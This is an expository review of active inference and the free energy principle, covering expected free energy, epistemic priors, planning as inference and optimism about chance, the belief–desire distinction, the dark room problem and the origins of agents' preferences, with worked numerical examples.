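Kenny compares the future part with the expected value of variational free energy, calculated without the two approximations in the usual derivation of G:

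KL[q(future states) || p(future states)] = (expected variational free energy) - H[q(future observations)]

The quantity in brackets has the same form as the free energy of the future, not the usual G, so Kenny's calculation supports Millidge and colleagues' view of what a genuine extension looks like. Kenny interprets the entropy term as a safeguard against overconfident predictions, and says that only experiments can show whether it is useful.

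The main advantage is computational. Standard mean-field algorithms never increase a divergence of this type at any update. This guarantee does not hold for G, which is not a divergence of a belief from a fixed model. Kenny also notes that evaluating plans would take much less computation if the order of the two distributions were reversed, since the agent would no longer need an approximate belief about the future.

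But this agent is no longer rewarded for gaining information, because the likelihood is the same in q and p and so cancels out of the future part. Two plans with the same predicted states get the same score even if one leads to a perfect cue and the other to a broken one. Kenny's method therefore unifies perception and action but does not explain why an agent would look at the cue just to gain information.

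### Adding priors that reward information

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take the opposite approach. They keep variational free energy as the only objective, for both the present and the future, and change the model so that G appears. In earlier work, van de Laar, de Vries and a colleague had given the future a separate objective by subtracting an information term from the free energy of future events.

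The model starts with the usual probabilities for observations, states, plans and unknown parameters, together with a preference distribution over states. Nuijten and colleagues then multiply it by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

| Prior over | Proportional to | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | exp(H[q(s\|plan)]) | Plans that keep many future states possible |
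| States | exp(-average H[q(o\|s,parameters)]) | States with predictable observations |
| Observations and states together | exp(KL[q(parameters\|o,s) \|\| q(parameters\|s)]) | Observations that teach the agent about the parameters |

With these priors, variational free energy becomes

F = average G of the plans + complexity + constant

Here G is risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. Complexity is the divergence of the agent's whole belief from the model without preferences or epistemic priors, and it limits how far the agent's expectations can drift from that model's predictions towards the agent's preferences.

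The proof relies on the fact that variational free energy contains the negative logarithm of every factor in the model. The preference distribution already contributes one part of the risk. Each epistemic prior is an exponential, chosen so that its negative logarithm supplies a term that would otherwise be missing. The prior over plans contributes the other part of the risk, the prior over states contributes the ambiguity, and the last prior contributes the novelty with a minus sign.

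Nuijten and colleagues compared the full objective, in three environments, with ordinary variational free energy plus preferences and with a version that adds only an *entropy correction*. This correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced in 2024, stops an agent from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favour. Where possible, the comparison also included sophisticated inference and standard planning with G.

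The first environment was a T-maze in which the agent could move only between neighbouring locations, so it had to plan up to four moves ahead. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. The agents without these priors never visited the cue and did about as well as guessing, with success rates of 48% with preferences alone and 52% with the entropy correction. Sophisticated inference and standard planning also succeeded every time, so the priors only matched existing methods here.

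The second environment, the Reactivity Maze, has five positions in a ring, and either of two may be the goal. Actions move the agent a fixed number of places, so the right action depends on where it is. A cue reveals the goal but then sends the agent to a random position. Reaching the correct goal earns 1 and reaching the wrong one costs 1. The agent can also turn down a control that makes its moves reliable, which makes it likely to end up in a safe state worth 0.33. The results over 200 episodes were:

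| Method | Mean reward | Reached the correct goal | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With epistemic priors | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.96 | 94% | 100% |
| Standard planning with G | 0.56 | 61% | 66% |
| Preferences alone | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy correction alone | 0.18 | 17% | 0% |

Standard planning did worse because it scores fixed plans. No fixed action is right after a jump to a random position, so the method undervalues the cue. The agent with epistemic priors can make each action depend on its position. Its advantage over standard planning therefore comes at least partly from using policies instead of plans, and is weak evidence about the effect of the priors. The agent with preferences alone is a better comparison, because it could also adapt its actions to its position. It went to the safe state every time.

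The third environment, DoorKey, is a standard test in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in another room. The agent could see only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The available software for sophisticated inference and standard planning could not run this task, because the software has to list every state and observation. Even in the small T-maze, a full table of beliefs needed 180,256 numbers. For the larger tasks, Nuijten and colleagues split the belief into separate factors for each time step, so its size grew only in proportion to the number of steps.

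Over 100 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors and the agent with only the entropy correction both succeeded 89% of the time. The agent with the entropy correction needed slightly fewer steps on average, 27.3 compared with 30.7. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent comes across the key and door as it moves around, so a special drive to seek information makes no difference. But the agent with preferences alone succeeded only 4% of the time. By their definitions, it differs from the full method only in lacking the epistemic priors, so the priors must help here. They may correct the same over-optimism as the entropy correction, since one of them is an entropy term, but the experiment did not test the three priors separately.

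Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are necessary and sufficient for seeking information. Their results in the T-maze and Reactivity Maze support sufficiency, but they show necessity only among the three objectives compared. In the two larger tasks, the agents made new plans after each observation, but the actions within a plan could depend on position and not on what a cue had shown. The experiments did not include an agent that seeks only reward but plans for how its beliefs will change. In the T-maze calculation with two moves, such an agent visits the cue without any epistemic term.

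### Are they really priors?

An ordinary prior is part of the model before inference begins. The agent that doesn't know whether its body is warm starts with a probability of 0.9 for warmth, and this number stays the same while the agent adjusts its belief q. An epistemic prior depends on q, so it changes whenever the belief changes. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the calculation as a search for a fixed point, a belief that minimises free energy under priors calculated from that same belief. Their optimiser converged reliably in all three environments.

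Convergence shows that the method is practical, but free energy still lacks its usual meaning. With a fixed model, free energy is an upper bound on a fixed surprisal. If the model changes with q, the agent can lower F by changing what it is trying to fit. Even the constant in the formula depends on q, because each epistemic prior must be divided by a number that makes its probabilities add up to 1, and that number changes with q. Without this division, the factors are not probability distributions.

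Statisticians sometimes base a prior on the design of an experiment or estimate it from data. These priors depend on the model or on observations, but not on the approximate belief that the calculation is meant to produce.

One could repair the epistemic priors by calculating them from the generative model instead of from q. The model already implies how varied the states would be under each plan, how predictable each state's observations are and how much an ideal reasoner would learn from an observation. The three factors would then stay fixed during inference, and F would again be a proper bound. F would equal the average G plus complexity only if the agent's beliefs agreed with the model's predictions, but the agent would favour informative plans either way.

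This version would also make it plain that the curiosity comes from the designer, who gives the agent a prior that informative plans are probable, just as a designer gives the temperature agent a prior that its body is at 37 degrees. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the priors so that G would appear. A defender of active inference can reply that all goals in the theory enter through priors, so a prior for curiosity is as legitimate as a prior for warmth. That is true, but it gives up the consistency argument's original claim that any planning agent that minimises free energy must be curious. An agent with the same objective and no epistemic priors went straight past the cue in all 200 episodes.

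## Can one model say both what is true and what is wanted?

Someone who believes the fridge is full and finds it empty should change the belief, but someone who wants it to be full should go shopping. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in *direction of fit*, because beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires call for changing the world to fit them. According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, explaining an action takes both, because a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Beliefs and desires can also vary independently. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum quote the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences," where credences are degrees of belief.

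Free-energy accounts represent both beliefs and desires as probabilities. If an agent assigns a high probability to a full fridge, we can't tell from the probability alone whether it expects the fridge to be full or wants it to be. An agent that treats its wishes as forecasts will expect good things to happen by themselves. If it instead wants whatever it forecasts, it will try to preserve whatever it is used to.

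### Acting on a false belief

If an agent uses one number as both its estimate of its body temperature and its target, then when its body cools to 35 degrees, it shivers only because it wrongly infers that its temperature is 36.6.

Movement raises the same difficulty. To reach for a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already holding it. But the hand is still at the person's side, and signals from the muscles and joints indicate this. If the brain gave these signals their normal weight, it would revise its prediction and the hand would not move. The standard explanation is *sensory attenuation*. The brain lowers the precision it assigns to evidence that the body has not yet moved, so the prediction persists until the reflexes fulfill it.

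In the temperature formula, an agent with a prior precision of 0.25 and a sensory precision of 1 infers a temperature of 35.4. If it cuts the sensory precision to one sixteenth, it infers 36.6. Raising the prior precision from 0.25 to 4 instead gives the same result, because only the ratio of the two precisions matters. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes precision as zero-sum for this reason. Evidence can hardly change a prediction that is strong enough to act as a desire, so that prediction can't also serve as a belief that follows the evidence.

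The push to act is proportional to sensory precision. Lowering this precision for both perception and action reduces the push from 0.4 to 0.1, while lowering it for perception only raises the push to 1.6. Attenuation therefore has to reduce the effect of sensory evidence on the belief without weakening the error signal that drives the reflexes.

The drawback is that the agent can't perceive its own movement properly while it is moving. As Yon and colleagues put it, one state can't represent both that a hand is by someone's side and that they would like it to be grasping a mug. Yet people keep track of both. When something unexpectedly disturbs a reaching movement, they correct it midway, which requires both a target and an estimate of where the hand is. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same worry about speech, since speakers need to monitor the results of their movements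 as they talk.

A defender could answer that the brain attenuates only the signals from muscles and joints, and tracks the hand by sight. That might work, but the brain would then need one variable for where the hand is and another for where it should go. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to the claim that no level does. The evidence from reaching supports their objection.

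Attenuation must also be timed, because the agent should ignore its senses when it is about to move and trust them otherwise. Junker and colleagues warn against explaining this timing by supposing that the agent adjusts its precision as it sees fit, because that would reintroduce desire without explaining it and place a second agent inside the first.

The temperature agent can still be a good controller. Its false belief does no harm as long as the agent uses it only to drive shivering. The belief becomes a problem when the agent needs the same estimate for something else, such as deciding whether it is warm enough to go outside.

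### Planning on good luck

An agent that compares plans can make a different mistake. If it treats its success as a fact and infers what must have led to it, it may infer lucky events as well as good actions.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with a utility of 2, or a long shot that gives 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The long shot has an expected utility of only 0.5. The agent uses control as inference, so the probability of success is proportional to the exponential of utility, and it starts with no preference between the options. Conditioning on success gives:

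| Option | Expected utility | Average exponential of utility | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 7.389 | 0.319 |
| Long shot | 0.5 | 15.741 | 0.681 |

The agent takes the long shot about two-thirds of the time, although it is worth a quarter as much as the safe option. A win contributes 14.841 of the long shot's total of 15.741, so an agent that assumes it took the long shot and succeeded assigns a probability of 0.943 to winning.

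This is correct as an inference about the past. If we learn that a gambler went home happy, we should suspect that they won. But it is a poor guide to choosing, because taking a long shot doesn't improve its odds.

According to Levine, the agent makes this mistake because it in effect assumes it can control chance as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true odds. In this example, the agent imagines that the long shot's probability of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.943, which gives it an expected utility of 4.714. The penalty for this change is the KL divergence, 1.958 nats. The resulting score is 2.756, higher than the safe option's 2. Levine warns that such policies can have disastrous results, because an agent that assumes even a little control over chance will act as if it can prevent the unlikely but terrible outcomes of risky actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement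 Learning For Economics* likewise treats the optimism as an artefact of exact inference.

Levine's remedy is to hold the odds fixed. The long shot then scores 0.5, and the agent chooses the safe option with probability 0.818. It still takes the long shot sometimes, but only because the method rewards random actions.

### Telling choices from chance

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) note that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. Comparing the lottery with a choice is the easiest way to see why.

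Consider the case where a room has ten doors. One door hides a prize worth 5, the others hide nothing, and the agent knows which is which. Entering the room is worth 5, because the agent can open the right door. But if the agent's model gives each door a prior probability of 0.1, and the agent evaluates the room by ordinary inference, the room scores 2.756, the same as the lottery, because one possibility in ten leads to 5 and the rest lead to nothing. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't show that the agent can choose the door but not the lottery ticket.

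Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write each type of inference as maximising the sum of an *energy* term, which is the same for every type, and an entropy term, which differs. (They define energy with the opposite sign and subtract it.) Ordinary inference includes the entropy of both outcomes and actions. Planning inference leaves out the entropy of the actions given the current state, so the agent gains nothing by keeping its actions random, and the solution is the best policy. Planning inference takes a maximum over actions where ordinary inference takes a sum or an average, so the room now scores 5.

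However, the lottery still scores 2.756. An agent that uses planning inference with these utilities would take the lottery every time, instead of two-thirds of the time. Removing this optimism requires a second step. If b multiplies the utilities, as in the preference distribution, the score of an option whose outcome depends only on chance is

score = (1/b) ln E[exp(b u)]

As b approaches zero, this approaches the expected utility. The lottery scores 1.501 when b is 0.5 and 0.629 when b is 0.1, and it falls below the safe option when b is less than about 0.68. The two steps have separate effects:

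| Method | Score of the room | Score of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, b = 1 | 2.756 | 2.756 |
| Ordinary inference, b near 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning inference, b = 1 | 5 | 2.756 |
| Planning inference, b near 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The safe option scores 2 throughout. The agent both enters the room and refuses the lottery only under planning inference with b near 0.

With the entropy correction, an agent maximises expected reward if each action has only one possible result or if the agent holds the true odds fixed. Otherwise, a term for the dynamics lets it infer better odds than it really has. Some accounts credit the correction with the whole improvement. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the corrected objective as maximising expected reward, although its appendix keeps the dynamics term.

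Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested planning inference on 5,000 small, randomly generated decision problems, varying how much chance affected the results of actions. When chance mattered a lot, an approximate version of planning inference estimated utilities and chose actions better than even exact versions of the other types of inference. When actions had nearly certain results, exact methods that look for the best fixed plan or the single most probable sequence of events did better than the approximation. This is expected, because without chance a method can't be too optimistic about luck, and a plan doesn't need to adapt to what happens.

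In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make its surroundings easier for someone following a fixed plan. A planner that considered only fixed plans did this and earned 0.33, while planning inference kept its ability to react and earned 1. Planning inference was also competitive on each of six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, but it clearly outperformed the most sophisticated rival only on the two sets where chance played a substantial part.

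Active-inference agents need the correction too. The epistemic priors that Nuijten and colleagues add to a model make free energy include an average of G, but the 2026 paper with Lukashchuk shows that this alone doesn't turn inference into planning. Because free energy is minimised, the correction is a penalty on the entropy of the agent's actions. In tests of 1,000 episodes each, the penalty made little difference by itself. It raised the success rate from 51.9% to 54.5% (within the margin of error) on a frozen lake with hidden holes, and from 1.2% to 5.5% in a cave with hidden pits and a monster. Adding terms that make the agent seek information raised these rates to 95.9% and 40.7%, but every version with those terms also had the penalty, so the tests don't show how well the terms would work without it.

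Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the designer of a planner has to choose the generative model, specify which variables the agent controls, infers or observes, and decide which entropy corrections to use. Only the corrections are specific to active inference. This complicates the idea that an agent's goals are just part of its model of the world, because the same probabilities can produce sensible planning or wishful thinking, depending on information that the probabilities don't contain.

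### A model for predicting and a model for judging

The usual active-inference agents for discrete problems avoid much of the difficulty by keeping predictions and preferences separate. They predict the results of each plan from the likelihood A, the transitions B and the initial beliefs D, and use the preferences C only to score those results. If a designer reversed C so that the rat in the T-maze preferred shocks to food, the rat would still read the cue the same way and predict the same outcome for each arm, but it would go to the other arm.

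Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. It therefore has a belief and a desire with different contents, which the agent that shivers cannot have about its temperature.

Junker and colleagues use this example to distinguish two versions of *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain works by minimising prediction errors. Its supporters and critics often confuse the two. In the *optimistic* version, an agent acts because it stubbornly predicts that things will go well. In the *preference* version, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, an agent chooses plans by expected free energy. They argue that only the preference version contains desires. The preferences in C guide the choice of plans, and the agent can revise its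 beliefs about the world without changing those preferences. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer also find belief and desire in different parts of active-inference models.

The standard textbook, by leading proponents Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, instead treats a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that a "belief" in this technical sense can have either direction of fit, depending on how the agent uses it. This seems right, because if C were a belief in the everyday sense, the agent in the blue world would be badly mistaken and ought to correct it. The agent's probabilities for its own plans are closer to a belief about what it will do, but it has to calculate them from C.

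The structural solution therefore restores most of the separation between beliefs and preferences that the theory was meant to remove. A, B and D describe the world, and the logarithm of C is a utility function. The agent still measures preferences and information in the same unit and can often use the same algorithms for perception and planning. This remaining unification is useful, but it is much weaker than the original claim that an agent can do without reward, value and utility.

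Millidge and colleagues instead conclude, from comparing active inference with control as inference, that active inference makes biased perception essential to successful action. They link this to *enactive* theories of the mind, which treat perception and action as one continuous process. This describes the shivering agent well, but the planning agent less well. In their own comparison, expected free energy is an average over the observations that the agent expects under each plan. If wishes biased those expectations, the agent would make the same mistake as the gambler.

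### Can predictions replace desires?

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the brain needs separate desires. Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* begins with the *dark room problem*. If people only minimised prediction error, we would expect them to shut themselves in a dark, quiet room, where their predictions would hardly ever fail, but they don't. The usual answer is that people also predict being fed and active, so their errors would grow as they became hungry or bored. Klein argues that such answers are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

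Junker and colleagues worry that choosing actions from predictions alone would take too much computation. People constantly have to choose between actions, and if each action has a value, they can compare the values. Without values, they would need conditional predictions, such as "if it is raining, and I am hungry, and the shop is open, I will take an umbrella and go out", for nearly every situation they might meet, including new ones.

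In a later paper, Klein adds an argument about learning. Suppose someone drinks because they predict that they drink water when thirsty. This prediction has to resist evidence, or a long thirsty walk would teach them that they don't drink when thirsty. But it also has to change when they learn that their tap water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contamination, but then it would need exceptions for everything else that might be wrong with the water. On a theory with desires, the person can value tap water less without changing their other beliefs.

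This is a serious problem for an agent driven by stubborn predictions. An agent with separate preferences can deal with contaminated water even more simply than Klein suggests. It already prefers health to illness, so it only has to learn that drinking the water now leads to illness, which is a change in its beliefs about consequences. The argument is stronger when the desire itself changes, as when someone grows tired of a favourite food. The agent then needs some way to revise its preferences, C, and Bayes' rule is not an obvious choice.

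In *Beyond desire?*, Andy Clark replies that the worry about motivation is misplaced, because desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs. According to Junker and colleagues, Clark treats a desire as a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. Desires differ in the periods they cover and in their precision, which determines how strongly they motivate. Wanting to be fit next year and wanting to stay on the sofa tonight would then be the same kind of state.

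This account needs only one kind of mental state and treats reflexes and long-term plans as differing only in degree. But it has trouble explaining which predictions motivate action. Someone standing on a roof can predict very confidently that they would fall if they jumped and that they would be indoors if they took the stairs, so confidence doesn't explain why they take the stairs. If precision also marks which predictions the agent should fulfil, then it measures both how sure the agent is and how much it wants something, which brings back the distinction between belief and desire.

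Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence that people can be motivated to do things they do not expect to benefit from. People with drug addictions can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe have no effect. Clark could reply that the compulsion is a precise prediction of one's own behaviour and the expected lack of pleasure is a separate prediction. Yon and colleagues themselves describe "wanting" in addiction in terms of expectations about one's future actions. The evidence from reaching is harder for Clark to answer because it concerns a single quantity, the position of the hand, for which the brain needs both an estimate and a target at the same moment.

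Junker and colleagues raise another problem for theories that rely only on predictions. A donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and has equally precise predictions of eating each one. They argue that it needs an intention to break the tie. Random noise in its brain could also break the tie, but they reject this reply because the options would then no longer be equal. Their reason for rejecting it is not very persuasive, since every real brain is noisy, and a small random disturbance could start the donkey moving without changing how attractive it finds either bale.

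Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend a version of the theory in which the brain gives priority to some predictions, which they call "first priors". They argue that people use first priors to make emotional sense of their situation. They keep the vocabulary of prediction but concede that some predictions have a special role. If first priors guide action and resist contrary evidence, a Humean could reasonably call them desires, and much of the remaining disagreement would be about words.

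How an agent revises such priors affects what it ends up wanting. If it updated its preferences from the same observations and by the same rule as its other beliefs, its preferences would come to match its expectations. After long enough in its blue world, the agent that preferred red would prefer blue.

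## Where do an agent's preferences come from?

Something other than ordinary learning must keep at least some of an agent's preferences fixed, or the agent will end up preferring whatever it is used to. Most of the debate about what this could be has centred on the dark room problem, the question of why an agent that minimises surprisal would ever leave a dark, quiet room.

### Why a dark room can be surprising

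In 2009, Friston and colleagues reported that friends new to the theory always objected that it implied they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. The researchers replied that this is a good description of going to bed, but that nobody can do it for long without entering surprising states, such as dehydration or low blood sugar.

This answer works only if dehydration has a high surprisal, and it isn't obvious why it should. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, who revived the problem in 2020, quote Klein's remark that someone lying in a dark room could predict perfectly well that they would get hungrier and hungrier, and then die.

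Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give a fuller reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation among the three. Friston distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signals, H(s), from their average surprisal under the agent's model, H(s|m). In a dark room H(s) is low, but the agent minimises H(s|m).

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. In a dark room its eyes always receive the same signal, so the entropy is zero, but every moment of darkness has a surprisal of 4.605 nats. Outdoors, where the eight scenes are equally common, the entropy is 2.079 nats and the average surprisal is 2.089. The animal should go outside, even though what it sees there is much less predictable. A cave-dwelling animal, whose model gives darkness a high probability, should stay where it is.

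The reply is correct if the animal's model does not change. But suppose the model is equivalent to 100 past observations, one of them of darkness, and the animal adds each new observation to the count. After 100 moments in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of 0.505, so darkness has a surprisal of 0.683 nats, while each daylight scene has a surprisal of 2.783 nats. The animal should now stay in the dark. The reply therefore works only if something other than predicting current input fixes some of the animal's priors.

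Thornton makes a related complaint in the dialogue. The claim that agents minimise surprise is true by definition if they may have any model at all, and if they may have none, it implies that they should all sit in the dark. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that each see a pink blob. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. One crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob more clearly. Another considers blobs normal and does nothing. A third considers the lack of texture improbable and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last one recognises the blob as a pink elephant and flees.

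Friston answers that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that many different animals live in the same wood, and that comparing them requires specifying a niche and a period over which to average. A more basic difficulty is that selecting the model with the lowest surprisal would bring back the dark room. An animal that expected only darkness and never left its room would have an average surprisal of zero, while the animal outdoors can never get below 2.079. Evolution doesn't select the animal in the dark room, because it would starve.

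### Optimism and curiosity

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone accept that an agent has a reason to leave a dark room if it predicts that it won't linger in one. They object that such predictions can explain any behaviour. One could say that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and that we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then no longer explained anything. Sun and Firestone fear that explanations based on self-prediction are likewise either false or trivially true.

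In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that agents have "optimistic predictions", which they make true by acting. An animal may keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and so keep looking for food. Some expectations about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain precision through habit, or through learning from parents and peers. A hunger striker temporarily gives an ideological expectation more precision than a bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, which makes the theory testable.

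Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily need. They doubt that anyone would stay even in this "Homeostatic Room". A defender can say that people are also optimistic about seeing friends and going for walks, but Sun and Firestone reply that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. In their view, the theory has reintroduced desires without acknowledging it.

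Sun and Firestone's charge is only partly fair. The mechanism only needs some predictions to be precise and resistant to evidence. It doesn't have to identify which ones are optimistic, since that is just our description of the result. But they are right that the theory doesn't explain why these predictions have a special status and others don't.

They also point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this person would drink more, and the friends would encourage it. This is a strong objection to a theory with only one kind of prediction. An active-inference agent with separate preferences can forecast the drinking, give it a low probability under its preference distribution and plan to avoid it. This answers the objection, but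 it does so by giving the agent something that works like a desire.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. An agent that minimises prediction error over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, so it should leave the room to explore, even if this causes more errors at first. They formalise this with expected free energy and say that its reward for information arises naturally from the mathematics. That claim is doubtful, because expected free energy doesn't follow from variational free energy without further assumptions, as Millidge and two of the same colleagues argued in another paper that year.

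Even if the mathematics were secure, curiosity would wear off. An agent that knows its house thoroughly expects to learn nothing from the kitchen or the dark cellar, so the value of information gives it no reason to go and eat. Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people who replay a favourite song, or who take a long-awaited trip when terminally ill, with little time left to use what they learn. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a paper from within the field on how organisms shape their surroundings, supports the view that curiosity is not enough. It equates the lowest free energy with having an accurate model when an agent has no preferences, and it relies on preferences to solve the dark room problem.

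### Evolution and the needs of the body

Natural selection is the most plausible source of preferences that don't depend on an individual's experience. Animals that acted to stay at 35 degrees instead of 37 would mostly have left no descendants. The descendants of those that survived can inherit a suitable set-point without working out why it is suitable. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of priors that agents may have from birth. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston adds that the body's form can embody a prior. For instance, a light-sensitive cell that responds only to certain wavelengths amounts to an assumption about the light an animal will meet.

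The reply to the dark room problem works because natural selection shapes an animal's preferences, and selection doesn't favor accurate predictions for their own sake. An animal that starves leaves no more offspring, even if it accurately predicted that it would starve.

Friston wants to go further and treat selection itself as a process that minimises free energy, and he notes that some researchers regard fitness and negative free energy as the same thing. Pacific salmon make this hard to accept. They swim upriver, breed once and die. Selection favours this because it leaves more descendants, even though it kills each fish and takes its body far outside the states in which a salmon can live. One could measure free energy over the lineage instead of the fish, but each fish's priors would then promote something other than its own persistence. Reproductive success would play the role that a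 utility function plays in other theories, even though no animal needs to represent it.

Evolution also leaves many preferences unexplained. It may give people thirst and a liking for company, but it can't have given anyone a wish to finish a crossword. Clark says in the dialogue that the gap between the general principle and an adult human mind is daunting, because culture and the accidents of history shape so much of what people do. Sun and Firestone's example of the ascetic shows that people can even adopt goals that conflict with inherited ones.

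### The states that make a creature what it is

Friston and Ao suggest a more direct source. Over a long time, an animal of a given kind occupies some states often and others hardly ever. Friston and Ao treat this long-run distribution as a probabilistic definition of the animal. For example, its temperature stays within certain limits, and if it went beyond them, the animal would no longer be the same kind of thing, usually because it would die. They conclude that an agent's surprisal "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent."

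On this view, it makes no sense to ask why a fish prefers water, because a creature that spent its life on land would not be a fish. The same reasoning answers the problem of the animal that expects only darkness. Even if the animal predicted its own starvation perfectly, starving would take it outside the range of states that define its kind.

However, the distribution records what a creature does, which can differ from what it prefers. In a 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues accept the consequence that rewards are just sensory states that an agent visits frequently. A wild animal in a poor habitat may be hungry for most of its life, so hunger would be one of its rewards. Someone with chronic back pain would find the pain more rewarding than their wedding day, because they are in pain more often. Friston could reply that the relevant distribution belongs to the species, not the individual.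 That would answer the back pain example, but not the hunger example if most members of the species are hungry most of the time.

A definition also doesn't explain how the distribution gets into the agent's own model. A biologist could work out the distribution by recording the temperatures of a thousand fish, but this wouldn't make any fish act on it. The fish needs a prior that matches the distribution closely enough, and that prior has to come from evolution, learning or some other process. A theorist can use the long-run distribution to decide which prior to attribute to an animal that already behaves successfully, but one of these processes is still needed to produce the prior.

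### How learning can erode a goal

The agent that shivers when it believes its body is warmer than its senses indicate shows what happens if learning sets the goal. Suppose the agent falls into cold water, which keeps its body at 35 degrees whatever it does. Its prior has a mean of 37 and a precision of 4, and each reading has a precision of 1, so the prior counts for as much as four readings. If the agent updates the mean with every reading, and keeps a precision of 4 when it acts, the results are:

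| Readings of 35 degrees | Mean of the prior | Push to act at 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 36.33 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 35.57 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 35.18 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 35.08 | 0.06 |

When the agent gets out of the water after 100 readings, it expects to be at about 35 degrees, so it hardly shivers, although it could easily warm itself to 37. If it can warm itself while it learns, its body temperature and the prior move towards each other and meet somewhere in between, at 36 degrees if both move at the same speed.

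An agent's free energy can be zero even when the state it expects is harmful. An agent that expects a body temperature of 35 degrees and is at 35 degrees has a free energy of zero, and so does an agent that expects 37 and is at 37. The two temperatures affect the body differently, but temperature readings contain no information about those effects. An animal that waited for evidence that 35 degrees was harmful might get that evidence too late to use it.

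The agent should still learn most things. It needs to know that its body is now at 35 degrees, that cold water cools it and that shivering warms it. Only the set-point must not change to match the temperature readings. A designer could give the agent a preference for staying healthy and let it learn the set-point by finding out which temperatures make it ill. But if the agent then adjusted its preference for health to match how healthy it usually was, it would have the same problem. At some level, the agent needs a preference that doesn't shift to match what it observes.

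Protecting every preference from revision would be a mistake too. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics, finds that she isn't, and revises the expectation. In their view, whether a prediction behaves like a goal or a belief keeps changing with how confident the agent is that it can reach the expected state. This is reasonable for ambitions, but if it applied to every preference, the agent in cold water would be right to give up on a body temperature of 37 degrees, and a starving person would be right to stop wanting food. Van de Cruys and colleagues avoid this by proposing that some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, which again makes evolution the source of those preferences.

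### Preferences as a record of experience

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) let agents learn all their preferences, using a method called Pepper. An agent first learns how its environment works by taking random actions. It then chooses actions by expected free energy over a series of episodes, starting with no preference for any state. After each episode, it adds to a count for each state it has been in, and the counts become its preferences in the next episode. In another version, the agent counts the rewards it has observed, but it treats a reward like any other observation, so it doesn't automatically prefer a high reward to a low one.

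Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for each of four rooms. If it spends nine moments in the first room and one in each of the others, the counts become 10, 2, 2 and 2. The agent now assigns a probability of 0.625 to the first room and 0.125 to each of the others. Going to the first room therefore has a surprisal of 0.470 nats, compared with 2.079 for any other room. The agent has acquired a preference of 1.609 nats for the first room, which may be due only to having spent more time there.

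Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper in a frozen lake, a standard grid of safe squares and holes, and in a three-dimensional world of tiles. On the lake, they ran 50 episodes of preference learning with ten random seeds and varied how much the environment changed. In a constant environment, the agents developed precise preferences and acted to satisfy them. When the environment kept changing, their preferences stayed uncertain and they continued to explore.

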